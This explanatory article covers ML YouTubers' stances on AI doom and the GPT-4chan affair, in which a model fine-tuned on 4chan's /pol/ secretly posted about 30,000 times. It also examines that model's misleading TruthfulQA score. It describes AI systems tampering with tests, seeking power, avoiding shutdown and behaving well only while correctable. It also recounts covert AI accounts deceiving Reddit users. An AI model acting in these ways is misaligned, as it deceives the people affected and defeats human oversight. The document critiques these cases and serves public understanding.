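# Machine learning researchers' YouTube channels that mock or stage debates over AI doom

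## Who runs these channels, and what is the argument about AI doom?

AI doom is an informal name for the claim that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science behind today's AI systems, disagree sharply about it. Some think the danger is real and possibly near, while others think the claim is premature, confused or funny. A few of these skeptics have large followings on YouTube, where they explain new research and give their opinions of the warnings.

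Two of these channels are especially well known. Yannic Kilcher analyzes research papers on camera and has mocked people who work on AI ethics and safety. Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) runs long interviews with scientists and philosophers, many of them skeptical of current AI, and occasionally stages a debate between someone who fears AI doom and someone who doesn't.

### Yannic Kilcher

Kilcher earned his doctorate in the data analytics lab at ETH Zurich. By the time the online magazine The Gradient interviewed him for its podcast episode *Yannic Kilcher on Being an AI Researcher and Educator*, he was chief technology officer of DeepJudge, which builds software for processing legal documents.

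In a typical video, he puts a new paper on the screen and works through it closely, often for 45 minutes or more, objecting when the methods don't support the claims. This description comes from *youtube channels* (2026), a guide to technical channels dated 28 April 2026, which also lists about 280,000 subscribers and roughly a video a week. The guide's notes mention failed web fetches, which suggests that a program compiled it, so the subscriber count is rough. A search found no dated count from later in 2026.

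Kilcher also makes news videos and commentary. His channel description, reposted on the website Upcarta, lists "issues of the AI community, and the broader impact of AI in society" alongside the papers. In it he also invites viewers to give money through SubscribeStar, Patreon or cryptocurrency, which he calls "completely optional and voluntary". The description is undated, and no public account of the channel's income was found.

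Kilcher's most notorious video, released in June 2022, was about GPT-4chan, a language model he had adapted to imitate a message board full of hate speech. A language model is a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, which lets it write. When The Gradient wrote about the affair that month, the video had 143,000 views, making it his fifth most watched. He had not monetised it, so advertising income wasn't his motive.

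### Machine Learning Street Talk

The podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) has been publishing since 24 April 2020. An early description lists Kilcher, Tim Scarfe and Keith Duggar as its managers. In February 2022 all three sat on the panel that interviewed Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern machine learning. By then MLST was describing Scarfe and Duggar as the people in charge and Kilcher as a regular guest. Its current description on Apple Podcasts says that Scarfe runs the show and that Duggar, who has a doctorate from MIT, appears regularly. It doesn't mention Kilcher, so an MLST episode from 2026 is not evidence of what he thinks. Neither text gives a date or reason for the change.

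The show is still active, and Apple's listing carried the label "Updated Weekly" in September 2026. A June 2026 copy of Rephonic's podcast directory page, *Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST)*, gives a total of 246 episodes. That is probably a little low, since MLST's own notes include episodes newer than any on the page. Rephonic ranks the show 44th among technology podcasts on Spotify in the United Kingdom and 121st on Apple Podcasts in the United States, with an average rating of 4.8 out of 5 from 706 ratings. Rephonic's listener numbers are behind a paywall. The only YouTube figure found is 150,000 subscribers, from *Machine Learning Street Talk Podcast*, an undated page by Choppity, a company that sells video-editing software.

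Neither Kilcher's channel nor MLST has a mass audience. By comparison, *youtube channels* lists the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown at 2.2 million subscribers and the programming channel Fireship at 4.1 million. The guide praises Kilcher and MLST for their technical depth and recommends them to people who build things with AI. If the two channels have much influence on the argument over AI doom, it is probably through such viewers.

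The finances of Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST) have changed more than its format. An early blurb called the show "unabashedly technical and non-commercial" and promised listeners "no annoying pitches". In February 2022 MLST announced a sponsor, Weights & Biases, which sells tools to machine learning developers. Weights & Biases also promoted Kilcher, inviting its users to put questions to him in *AMA with Yannic Kilcher, ML & AI Content Creator*. MLST's episode notes from around the beginning of 2026 advertise Prolific, a firm that supplies data from human participants, and a conference held by the chipmaker Nvidia, with a computer as a prize for listeners who register through Scarfe's link. One episode on Rephonic's list, an interview with two Prolific executives, has "[Sponsored]" in its title. A reviewer on the same page complains that whole episodes now feel like advertisements.

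There is no sign here that a sponsor has paid for an opinion about AI doom. But Nvidia profits from the growth of AI, so a viewer who hears a guest play down the dangers may want to know who paid for the advertisement before the interview.

### The case for AI doom in four steps

Most versions of the argument for fearing AI doom include four claims, about capability, goals, power and correction.

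The capability claim is that AI systems will become better than people at most of the work people do to get what they want, including research, engineering, planning, persuasion and breaking into computers. Such a system would have to produce better plans than its human opponents and be able to carry them out, but it wouldn't have to be conscious or resemble a human mind. Those who make the claim point out that nothing known in physics limits intelligence to the human level, and that several of the richest companies in the world are trying to exceed it.

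The next claim is that nobody yet knows how to reliably achieve alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Engineers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims into it line by line. The training process repeatedly scores the system's behaviour and adjusts it towards whatever scores well. This can go wrong in two ways. The score may be a poor stand-in for what the engineers want, as when a programming system is rewarded for passing tests and learns to tamper with them. Or the score may be fine, but the system may learn a habit that matches it during training and departs from it in conditions that training never covered. People who make this claim therefore treat good behaviour in the laboratory as weak evidence of alignment.

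Newcomers tend to find the power claim strangest. For almost any goal, such as curing a disease or making money for a shareholder, a plan in which the system stays switched on will usually achieve more than one in which someone turns it off halfway, and a plan with more money, computers and access will usually beat a plan with less. A system that is good at finding effective plans will therefore tend to find plans that involve gaining power and avoiding shutdown. This doesn't require hatred of humans or a survival instinct. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this pattern instrumental convergence. Power is of little use to a program that answers one question and stops, so the argument depends on the system pursuing goals over a long stretch of time. Critics often attack that assumption.

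The last part of the argument is about correcting mistakes. People fix most dangerous technologies by trial and error. When a bridge falls, engineers build the next one differently. This may fail with AI, the argument goes, because a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals could behave well for as long as people were able to correct it, and because companies and governments in a race have reasons not to pause and check for problems. If people permanently lose control, the result is an existential catastrophe, which means either human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

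Since each claim builds on the ones before, a person can put rough numbers on them and multiply. The product is that person's P(doom), the stated probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe. Someone who gives the capability claim 80%, and each of the other three an even chance provided that the earlier ones hold, gets

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, or 10%.

Put 80% on all four and the answer is about 41%. Keep 80% for capability but allow only 10% for each of the rest, and it falls to 0.08%, or about one in 1,250. These numbers are invented to show the arithmetic; they are nobody's forecast. They do show why intelligent people can end up so far apart without disagreeing wildly about any single claim. They also set a standard for the sceptic. Rejecting one claim is enough to bring down the whole argument, but only if the rejection is confident. Somebody who merely halves the odds of one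 claim halves the total, and half of 10% is still a frightening number when the subject is extinction. (The chain also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI on purpose to make weapons, so a low answer is no general certificate of safety.)

### What the sceptics deny

Capability scepticism is doubt about the first claim. Its proponents hold that current AI methods can't reach or exceed human reasoning. Machine Learning Street Talk gave this view a lot of airtime in early 2022. Walid Saba, a computer scientist, argued there that using large statistical models to understand language was like trying to memorise infinity. Yasaman Razeghi, of the University of California, Irvine, presented research in which models did better on reasoning problems whose terms had appeared more often in their training data. The channel went further in its notes, concluding that the models did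 well only because they had memorised the data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field, made his third appearance that February.

The show promises AI coverage "with the hype surgically removed", and that aim may incline its host to doubt AI doom. The forecast that machines will soon outthink people is common in both company marketing and arguments for AI doom, so a host who distrusts the marketing will tend to distrust the warnings too. One reviewer on Rephonic complains that the host is "just against LLMs", the large language models behind chatbots.

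Risk scepticism is a separate position. Risk sceptics doubt that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, even if it were very capable. They can accept the capability claim and reject one of the others. Some reject the claim about goals because they think a model that learns from human writing will also absorb human purposes. Others reject the power claim, arguing that the urge to dominate is a product of animal evolution and has no reason to appear in a machine. And some think correction will work because progress will be gradual, with plenty of small accidents to learn from before any large one.

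A person can hold one of these positions without the other. Someone may think language models are a dead end and still believe that a machine that did surpass us, built by some other method, would be very dangerous. For that person, scepticism about capabilities only means that any danger is further off. Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), by contrast, may expect enormously capable AI and welcome it. Their movement wants technological growth, including AI, to go as fast as possible. Guillaume Verdon, who co-founded the movement, debated Connor Leahy on MLST, where Leahy argued that AI is dangerous.

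Not every guest fits the scheme neatly. The computational neuroscientist Jeff Beck, for example, seems to accept much of the claim about goals while doubting where it leads. In an episode from around the start of 2026, he told Scarfe that rogue superintelligence worried him less than people becoming couch potatoes who merely approve or reject what an AI produces. That sounds like risk scepticism, and the episode notes from Machine Learning Street Talk commend his "refreshingly grounded stance". But as a safeguard, he also proposed working out an AI system's goals from how people actually behave, changing them only in small steps, and avoiding sweeping commands such as an order to end world hunger. These precautions make sense only if badly specified goals are a real hazard.

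The guests are not all on one side either. Rephonic's list of recent guests includes Dan Hendrycks, co-author of a paper on strategy for superintelligence. A reviewer on Rephonic complains about the moderation of a conversation between the scientist Stephen Wolfram and Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known believer in AI doom.

### AI ethics is a different quarrel

AI ethics here means work on harms that AI does to people now, such as discrimination, abuse and experiments without consent. This work doesn't depend on any of the four claims, because even a crude chatbot, far from a superior intelligence, can send abuse to a stranger.

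The objections to GPT-4chan that The Gradient reports concern hate speech and the use of unwitting forum members as experimental subjects, not extinction. This is easy to miss because "AI safety" is also the usual name for work on preventing catastrophe. The same article calls Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a leading critic of the experiment, an "AI safety researcher", and one of Kilcher's defenders on Twitter complained of "safety people". Many AI ethics researchers regard talk of extinction as a distraction from present harms, so mocking them is not the same as mocking belief in AI doom.

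### What technical fluency covers

Kilcher and the MLST hosts can understand and build the kind of system they discuss, and few journalists who cover AI could do either. Kilcher reviews new papers for an audience of specialists and made GPT-4chan by fine-tuning an existing model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In one 2022 episode, Scarfe explained spline theory, which treats a neural network as a patchwork of simple linear functions.

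This knowledge helps more with some of the four claims than with others. It bears directly on what present systems can do and fairly directly on how training gives a system its goals, though forecasting the systems of ten years from now takes a different skill from explaining today's. The power claim is about how any effective planner would behave, and philosophers and economists have as much to say about that as programmers. Whether people would correct a dangerous system in time depends on computer security, company politics and what governments do under pressure, which a doctorate in machine learning doesn't teach. People who have spent years on catastrophic risk have studied more of these subjects, but they have no past AI catastrophe to learn from either.

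## What was GPT-4chan, and was it "more truthful" than GPT-3?

Yannic Kilcher released his video about GPT-4chan on 3 June 2022, after letting the model post for several days on the message board it imitated, without telling anyone there. AI ethics researchers condemned the experiment. In the video, Kilcher said the model was more truthful than GPT-3, the best-known language model of the time, made by OpenAI. GPT-4chan did score higher than GPT-3 on a published test, but viewers had to know how the test worked to see why this did not make it more truthful in any ordinary sense.

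### How Kilcher built it

The message board /pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect", is part of the anonymous forum 4chan. The Next Web describes it as 4chan's most active board, with around 150,000 posts a day. Much of what people write there is racist, antisemitic or misogynist. In 2020 a group of researchers published an archive of /pol/ covering three and a half years up to 2019, with about 134.5 million posts in 3.3 million threads.

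Kilcher started with GPT-J, a free model already trained to write general English, and fine-tuned it on the archive. GPT-J has about six billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine which words it predicts. Fine-tuning changed those numbers until the model's predictions resembled /pol/ posts. This took one pass through the archive, according to *GPT-4chan*, the model card (documentation published with a model) that Kilcher posted under the username ykilcher. He also built the board's thread structure into the system so that the bot could take part in a discussion.

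GPT-3 would have been harder to use for this kind of bot. Kathryn Cramer, a graduate student at the University of Vermont, pointed out in Vice's *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’* (2022) that GPT-3 had guardrails against it. GPT-J had no such protection, because anyone could download and change it.

The project took about three months. Andrey Kurenkov, a Stanford doctoral student who wrote the account in The Gradient, looked through the messages on Kilcher's public chat server and found that Kilcher had meant to write a research paper. The bots were to undergo a sort of Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Kilcher later dropped the paper.

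He was pleased with the model, which he called "good, in a terrible sense". He was especially struck that it could talk coherently about events long after its training data ended. It could do this because a language model continues whatever text it receives. A thread about a news story from 2022 gives it many of the names and details it needs for a plausible reply, even if its training data contained nothing about the story.

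### Ten bots on the board

Kilcher began with a single bot. The flag of the Seychelles appeared beside its posts, and users started calling it "seychelles anon" ("anon" is 4chan's word for an anonymous user), according to The Verge's *YouTuber trains AI bot on 4chan’s pile o’ bile* (2022). Kilcher switched the bot off after 48 hours. Most users had not realised that nine more bots had been running for the last 24 hours.

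The bots made about 15,000 posts that day, or one every six seconds. Kilcher says this was more than 10% of all posts on the board. His figure is plausible, since 15,000 is a tenth of the daily total that The Next Web gives. He then made some improvements and ran the bots for another day. By the end they had written more than 30,000 posts in about 7,000 threads.

Users first became suspicious because of the number of posts. One account seemed to be posting everywhere at all hours, and people opened threads to work out who was behind it. Some guessed it was a bot, while others suspected a government agent or a team. One user, quoted in Mellor's (2022) Fortune report *‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’*, wrote that the posts didn't "add up to a single anon". A few users rejected the bot theory because the replies didn't read like a bot's.

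The model's many empty replies gave it away. Users of /pol/ often reply with a picture and no words. The model had learned from text alone, so it copied the habit by leaving the text blank, but it couldn't attach a picture. Mellor reports that users went on accusing each other of being bots even after Kilcher had shut the bots down. Kurenkov noticed that nobody in these discussions suggested a language model, even after they had concluded that a bot was posting.

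This was an easy Turing test because posts on /pol/ are short and anonymous, and a strange or incoherent message doesn't stand out there. Kilcher told The Verge that the bots made "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". The users also didn't know that they were supposed to be telling people from machines. Still, the experiment showed that one person with a free model could supply a tenth of a busy forum's posts for a day, and that most of the forum would notice only one of his ten bots.

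It's unclear how much of the output was hateful. Cramer tried the model's public demo with four harmless tweets and got offensive or conspiratorial replies to three of them. In her Hugging Face discussion, *Decision to Post*, she argued that perhaps 20,000 of the 30,000 posts were toxic. Four trials can't support an estimate that precise, because three out of four is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all. Kilcher told Vice that his bots were "by far the mildest, most timid content" on 4chan, but he gave no count.

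### What Kilcher released, and how Hugging Face removed it

Kilcher announced the project on Reddit in a post titled *This is the worst AI ever*. The post linked to a website where anyone could try the model, the code for running it on a server, and the trained model on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. It also linked to the archive of /pol/ posts, which was already public.

The model card warned that the model was very likely to produce racism, sexism, homophobia and antisemitism. It strongly recommended against deploying the model in the real world unless its behaviour was well understood and the deployer set strict limits. It also suggested using the model to detect toxic language. A researcher could compare the probabilities that GPT-4chan and the original GPT-J assign to a sentence. If the probability is much higher under GPT-4chan, the sentence probably resembles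 the writing on /pol/. The card described early results as promising.

Kilcher did not release the code for the bots, which he described to The Verge as "engineering-wise the hard part". He also withheld the bots' conversations with users, but offered them to AI researchers who contacted him. When critics said that he had made automated abuse easier, he pointed out that the bot code was not public. Its absence was a real obstacle but a limited one because, as The Gradient objected, he had already done the steps that required knowledge of AI, which left a malicious programmer with an ordinary programming job.

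Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release. A Hugging Face employee later said that the company's "gating" feature, which restricts who can download a model, wasn't ready, and that the company should probably have asked Kilcher to wait. Hugging Face at first decided to keep the model up, provided that the model card and the video carried clear warnings and that visitors couldn't run the model on its page. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, defended this decision in the discussion on the model's page, but called the posting on 4chan "pretty bad and inappropriate". He thought researchers could learn from a model trained on such data, partly because other language models had already been trained on some text from places like 4chan.

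Several people in the discussion replied that if gating was coming, the model should come down until the feature was ready. Hugging Face rushed the feature out and applied it to GPT-4chan, but soon disabled access altogether. By then people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times, according to The Gradient, and some had posted copies elsewhere, so the model was harder to find but still available.

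### What TruthfulQA measures

The claim about truth rests on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions on subjects where many people believe something false. It tests whether language models repeat popular misconceptions. Models could be expected to do this because they predict what text comes next, and if people often write that a myth is true, the myth is a good prediction.

A model that imitates people better may therefore score worse. The designers tested several sizes of GPT-3, and the larger versions gave fewer truthful answers than the smaller ones, although larger models do better on most tests.

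TruthfulQA comes in two forms. In the multiple-choice form, the tester computes the probability the model assigns to each listed answer as a continuation of the question, and treats the most probable one as the model's choice. The score is the share of questions on which this choice is the true answer. In the written form, which the designers recommend, the model writes its own answer and a person or a program judges whether it is truthful.

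GPT-4chan scored 22.5% on the multiple-choice form of the test, answering 184 of 817 questions correctly. Random guessing gets 22.6%. GPT-J and GPT-3 scored slightly lower than GPT-4chan, so all three models did worse than chance. A new model from the AI company Anthropic scored 31% at around the same time, so language models could do better.

Kilcher wrote in the model card that GPT-4chan "significantly" outperformed the other two. The card's table comparing it with GPT-J counts a difference as significant if it exceeds the standard error, which is how far a score typically moves by luck. For a score of 22.5% on 817 questions, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. Scientists usually require a difference about twice the relevant standard error, so the card's "significantly" is a weaker claim than most readers would think. The 0.1-point difference between GPT-4chan and guessing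 is noise by either standard.

### How a model improves by guessing

It may seem impossible to do worse than chance without trying. An invented question shows how it happens.

Suppose a question on the test is why a bull charges at a matador's cape, with four possible answers: the cape is red, it is moving, it smells of grass, or the bull mistakes it for a cow. The correct answer is that the cape is moving. The idea that bulls charge at red is a popular myth, and it will appear many times in the human writing used to train a model.

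On 100 questions like this one, a model that chose the myth 70 times, the true answer 12 times, and each of the two sillier answers 9 times would score 12%. Random guessing among the four answers would average 25%.

Suppose that further training damages the model's memory of these subjects. On half the questions it chooses as before, and on the other half it now guesses. It can expect to get

50 × 0.12 + 50 × 0.25 = 6 + 12.5 = 18.5

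questions right. Its score has risen by more than half, and it knows nothing about bulls that it didn't know before. If the training wiped out its preferences on the remaining questions too, it would reach 25%.

Kurenkov argued in The Gradient that this is probably what happened to GPT-4chan, with fine-tuning on millions of message-board posts erasing some of the misconceptions GPT-J had learned and moving its answers towards chance. He added that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings of characters would have produced an even better result.

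GPT-4chan's score gives no reason to think that imitating a distrustful board made it more accurate. Kilcher said that the model had captured the board's "deep distrust of any information whatsoever", which might have made it less likely to repeat popular myths. But a model that avoided the myths should do better than chance. In the example, ruling out the red cape leaves three answers, and a blind guess among those is right a third of the time. GPT-4chan's score was almost exactly what guessing would produce. The model wasn't necessarily guessing, since it could have reached the same total by being right about some subjects and badly wrong about others.

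### Why a rude non sequitur can count as truthful

GPT-4chan also did better than its rivals on measures that use written answers rather than listed options, so guessing among options can't explain that result.

The benchmark's definition of truth probably explains the result. The benchmark counts an answer as truthful "if it avoids asserting a false statement", and explicitly allows a model to refuse to answer, express uncertainty, or say something true but irrelevant. This rule is sensible for some purposes, because a model that answers "I don't know" is less dangerous than one that makes up an answer, and a test of honesty shouldn't mark it down.

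However, the rule means that a model can earn credit without knowing anything. A model that answered every question with "no comment" would get a perfect score for truthfulness. GPT-3 may answer the question about the bull by saying that red makes bulls angry, which is false. A model trained on /pol/ may instead tell the questioner to get off the internet, which can pass as truthful because it contains no false statement.

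The Gradient raises this as a possibility, but confirming it would require reading a sample of the answers and counting how many were correct, evasive or irrelevant. None of the accounts of the affair reports such a count. Kurenkov also doubted the grading. The program that rates written answers is a version of GPT-3 trained for the job, and GPT-4chan's replies were probably unlike the answers it was trained to rate, so its ratings of them may be unreliable.

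### Was the benchmark the target?

Kilcher later said the result showed that the test was flawed. If that was his point all along, "more truthful" was a joke about the benchmark, and a fairly good one, because a test that ranks a hate-speech bot above GPT-3 for truthfulness is flawed.

Some of his words in the video fit this reading. According to Mellor, he declared that training on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably leads to a more truthful model". AI Business' *AI community condemns YouTuber's language model prank* quotes him calling it "more truthful, yes more truthful, than any other GPT out there". Such solemn praise for a machine that produces slurs is hard to take as entirely serious. Mellor and The Next Web both report that Kilcher acknowledged the benchmark's shortcomings.

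Elsewhere Kilcher made the claim seriously. The model card warns readers not to treat the model's outputs as "correct" or "truthful", but its next sentence cites the TruthfulQA result in the model's favour and describes the benchmark as a measure of truthfulness. On 5 June, when a critic accused him of designing a model to produce harmful content, Kilcher replied on Twitter that it was more truthful than GPT-3 by "standard truthfulness benchmarks". That defence works only if the benchmark is sound.

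Kurenkov wrote in The Gradient that, to his knowledge, Kilcher had not presented the result anywhere as evidence of a flawed test. That claim goes too far, because Vice quoted Kilcher on 7 June as saying that some of his results had "exposed weaknesses in current benchmarks", and Kurenkov was still revising his article on 13 June. But he was right that the model card and the tweet, which most people looking up the result would find, did not present it that way.

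Others gave Kilcher more credit. When Delangue explained why Hugging Face had kept the model, he cited the result as an insight into the limits of existing benchmarks. Annette Vee, of the University of Pittsburgh, criticized the release, but in *Automated Trolling* (2022) she called the point about TruthfulQA compelling and counted it as a legitimate contribution to AI research.

That seems too generous to the experiment as Kilcher ran it. The result does illustrate two weaknesses in the benchmark. Scores below chance are a poor way to rank models, and the rule for written answers can reward irrelevant ones. But the designers had already stated that rule, and anyone could work out the score for guessing. To show that the benchmark was at fault, Kilcher needed to compare his model's score with the score for guessing and then rule out that 4chan had taught the model something. Kurenkov's random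 strings would have been an easy way to test the second point. If a copy of GPT-J trained on gibberish had also beaten GPT-3, it would have been very hard to keep calling the result truthfulness.

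## What was Kilcher mocking, and were his critics right?

Most of Kilcher's recorded jokes are about AI ethics researchers. The row over GPT-4chan was about hate speech and consent, so it isn't an example of an expert laughing at AI doom. Kilcher has laughed at AI doom too, but the clearest record is a few minutes of a November 2023 podcast interview.

Kilcher's critics were right that he experimented on people without asking them, and that he gave a harmful tool to anyone who wanted it when he could easily have limited it to researchers. They had much less evidence that the tool did serious damage, and four years later there still seems to be none.

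### AI ethics researchers

On 7 June 2022, four days after the video came out, Kilcher tweeted, "AI Ethics people just mad I Rick rolled them." Rickrolling means tricking people into opening a link to a 1987 pop song, so he was presenting his critics as victims of a harmless prank. He told Vice that he heard only "vague grandstanding statements" about harm, which he compared to a magic word. Andrey Kurenkov wrote in The Gradient that Kilcher had criticised AI ethics researchers before, in a video and on Twitter.

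The joke implies that people who call something harmful should be able to say whom it hurts, how, and how much worse off those people are than they would have been without it. Otherwise, they can call anything they dislike harmful.

This is a reasonable demand, but some of his critics had gone a long way towards meeting it, so his joke would better suit vaguer critics. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, the most prominent, named the people at risk (forum users, many of them teenagers), explained how they might be hurt, and proposed a specific way to restrict the model.

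### Companies that keep their models private

Kilcher also ridicules the belief that powerful models are safer when companies keep them private. OpenAI acted on that belief in 2019, when it held back the full version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3. As Vee recounts, the company feared people would use it for impersonation, misleading news and automated abuse, but it eventually released the model.

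After OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Kilcher helped lead OpenAssistant, a volunteer project to build an open equivalent. He says that others did more of the work and that he was "mostly the noisemaker". In his view, the project's lasting result was a collection of human-written data that anyone could use to train an assistant.

In Super Data Science's podcast episode *OpenAssistant* (2023), the host Jon Krohn described the case for private models, which is that the owner can control who uses a system if it becomes dangerous. Kilcher called this a "strange idea". He said that in practice the owners end up controlling everyone else, because big companies draft the regulations and lobby for them. He accused OpenAI of wanting rules so that nobody could catch up with it.

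This is a serious argument about power, but it doesn't settle the question of safety, since a rule can benefit OpenAI and still prevent a disaster. The usual case for open software, that more people can find and fix its flaws, is also weaker for AI models. Most users of ordinary software have every reason to install a published fix, but people who want a model to produce abuse will keep the copy they have. After Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan, for example, people could still get it from the Internet Archive or by torrent, which shares files without a central host.

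### What he has said about extinction

Krohn also asked how big a problem alignment would be. According to the Super Data Science transcript, Kilcher distinguished two senses of the word. He was "a big fan" of alignment in the sense of an assistant that understands a request and carries it out properly. The other sense was making sure that AI "doesn't destroy us at some point", and he said he didn't know how to engage with that discussion because it turned into philosophy within half a sentence. He imitated it: "Oh no, but the Mesa optimizer can self optimize beyond transhumanism."

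"Mesa-optimizer" is a real term in alignment research for a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, possibly a different one from what its trainers intended. The rest of the sentence is deliberate nonsense. Kilcher seems to be complaining that people discuss extinction in terms an engineer can't test or use. That is a fair criticism of some of the writing on the subject, but it isn't a reason to think the danger is small.

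Kilcher declined to discuss the risk and didn't claim that it was small. He didn't reject the capability claim either. He said that a perfect predictor of the next word would be close to human intelligence, and perhaps beyond it at some tasks, but that he had "no idea" whether current methods would get there.

Later in the interview, though, he came close to a main premise of the case for AI doom. When a listener asked how to make models robust to unexpected consequences, Kilcher replied that "you really can't". Engineers can add systems that detect failures, and they can train away a bad behaviour, but only if they can name it first. He thought this was acceptable in products like ChatGPT, because a user who gets a bad answer just clicks "regenerate". People who fear AI doom also say that engineers can't train away failures they haven't thought of, but they worry about systems that act in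 the world, where there may be no chance to try again.

His other argument was that some people benefit from "banging the doom drum". These included companies that want to hold back competitors and people who win attention with extreme opinions, whom he called "all the doomers and all the forever criticizers". He said the second group points out flaws in language models to get clicks and make money from them. He thought audiences should consider these motives and discount what they hear accordingly.

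These people are an odd group to put together, because those who make a career of pointing out flaws in language models are often capability sceptics, who disagree about the facts with people who expect AI doom. A shared appetite for attention is a good reason to check their claims, but it can't show that both sides are wrong. Kilcher's suspicion would also apply to Kilcher himself, who had over 230,000 subscribers at the time and mentioned sponsors he hadn't yet invoiced.

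A few minutes of conversation are weak evidence of Kilcher's settled view, and he may have said more about extinction elsewhere or changed his mind since.

### Did he need the users' consent?

Oakden-Rayner is a doctor who directed medical imaging research at the Royal Adelaide Hospital. She rewrote Kilcher's experiment as a research proposal, which Mellor quotes. The plan was "to see what happens" when a bot posted 30,000 discriminatory comments on a forum with many underage users, without telling them or getting their consent. She said no ethics board would approve it.

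She argued in the Hugging Face discussion that KCramer had opened that medicine has strict rules on consent because researchers have a long history of harming powerless people without asking them. She objected to the model's posting and its unrestricted release, but not to building it from 4chan posts and testing how it behaved.

Kilcher replied that he wasn't an academic. He told Vice that he was a YouTuber and that this was "a prank and light-hearted trolling". He was right that no board had authority over him, since, as Vee points out, he was working outside any institution. But the reasons for asking for consent don't depend on who employs the experimenter. He also didn't treat the project purely as a prank. He had planned a paper, kept the bots' conversations for researchers, and defended the model by its research value, so he could hardly disown the obligations of research.

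His better reply was that people on /pol/ expect bots and abuse, so a few more abusive bot posts would make no difference to them. Critics disagreed. Anna Rogers, an AI researcher, compared reading such posts to passive smoking, where each dose is small but the effects add up. Roman Ring, an engineer at the AI company DeepMind, thought the bots might have pushed someone "over the edge". Brookings, a research institute in Washington, argued in its TechStream newsletter that the bots reinforced users' impression of how common such language was there.

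The Brookings answer is the strongest because it identifies something that more of the same posts would change, which is how widely readers think their views are shared. People judge this partly by how often they see those views, and for a day at least a tenth of the posts /pol/ users saw were written by a bot. This could matter on a board that people had linked to white-supremacist violence, including the mass shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022. Nobody measured whether the posts changed any reader's opinions, but over two days the effect was probably small.

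Ethics boards sometimes allow researchers to deceive people, usually if the risk is low and the researchers explain themselves afterwards. Kilcher revealed the experiment in a video on his own channel. According to Brookings, nobody told the message board's users that they were dealing with an AI. He could easily have posted a notice there.

### Would an ethics board have stopped it?

A later case at the University of Zurich (not ETH Zurich, where Kilcher took his doctorate) gives some idea. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, revealed that researchers from the university had secretly run AI accounts on the forum for months, posting more than 1,700 comments. In some, the AI pretended to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. The researchers also used a model to guess users' age, sex and politics from their earlier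 posts, so that it could tailor its arguments to them.

A university ethics committee had advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the forum's rules, which banned undisclosed AI content. The advice wasn't binding, and they went ahead without telling anyone on the forum. So ethics review doesn't reliably prevent secret AI experiments on the public. Oakden-Rayner may still have been right about Kilcher's experiment, because a plan to mass-produce hate speech is much harder to approve than a study of persuasion.

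The deception was arguably worse on Reddit, because people go to r/changemyview for sincere argument, while nobody expects much sincerity on /pol/. But the Reddit users could complain to the university, which formally warned the lead researcher, and the team agreed not to publish its results. In Kilcher's case, Hugging Face could remove a file and other researchers could criticise him, but no institution could hold him to account.

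### Did the release make abuse easier?

Kilcher had posted 30,000 messages in a few days by himself. Arthur Holland Michel, who writes about AI for the International Committee of the Red Cross, asked Vice's readers to imagine what a team of ten or a hundred people could do with the same system.

Kilcher responded by asking Oakden-Rayner for a concrete instance of harm that someone could cause with GPT-4chan but not with GPT-2, GPT-J or "a simple database of swear words". He told Vice that the model was hard to aim at a particular target and would misbehave in odd ways. He also pointed out that most websites require a login and that even 4chan had eventually blocked him. On Twitter he conceded that the effect of more information "is never exactly zero", but doubted that it was significant here.

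Kilcher was asking the right question, because the harm done by a release comes from what it lets people do that they couldn't do already. GPT-J and the archive of /pol/ posts were both free, so a capable programmer could have repeated his work. But a programmer who knew nothing about AI could not have done so easily, which was the objection in The Gradient.

The swear-word comparison also contradicts Kilcher's praise of the model in his video. A list of swear words can't follow a discussion or talk about recent events. If GPT-4chan was as impressive as he said, it was also more useful than a list to anyone who wanted to flood a forum. His point about aiming the model counts against some uses, such as a campaign against a named person, but not against flooding a forum, which doesn't require aiming.

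Kilcher also had an easy alternative to releasing the model publicly. Oakden-Rayner suggested a system like those for sensitive medical data, in which researchers register, describe their project and sign an agreement. Hugging Face had no such system ready, but Kurenkov noted that Kilcher could have asked researchers to email him for the model, as he did for the bots' conversations. Kurenkov also listed four other teams that had trained models to generate hate speech for research on detecting it, and none of them had released such a model. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, similarly argued that training the model could be a fruitful experiment, and that Kilcher could even have defended some posting on 4chan as part of a rigorous study, but it questioned why he would give the model to the public and lose control of it.

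### What "no documented harm" can show

On 6 June, Kilcher complained that nobody had shown him any harm, but three days after the release was far too early to make that complaint. Os Keyes, a doctoral student at the University of Washington, told Vice that the harm was foreseeable and that asking for proof missed the point. Keyes said that if someone throws petrol-station gift cards over a prison wall, we needn't wait for the first released prisoner to start a fire before calling it stupid.

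Four years later, the defence deserves to be taken more seriously. There seems to be no public report of anyone using the released model for harassment or propaganda. This is evidence in Kilcher's favour, but its strength depends on whether anyone would have noticed such misuse. GPT-4chan produces ordinary text, and readers can't tell from an abusive post which program wrote it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there was a 30% chance of someone misusing the model on a small scale, and that people would trace such misuse back to GPT-4chan one time in five. After years without a report, the chance that misuse happened is

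(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.94, or about 26%.

The lack of reports has hardly changed the estimate. People might trace a large campaign four times in five, so the same calculation lowers the probability of one from 30% to about 8%. GPT-4chan therefore probably didn't power a major hate campaign, but it remains unclear whether it powered small ones.

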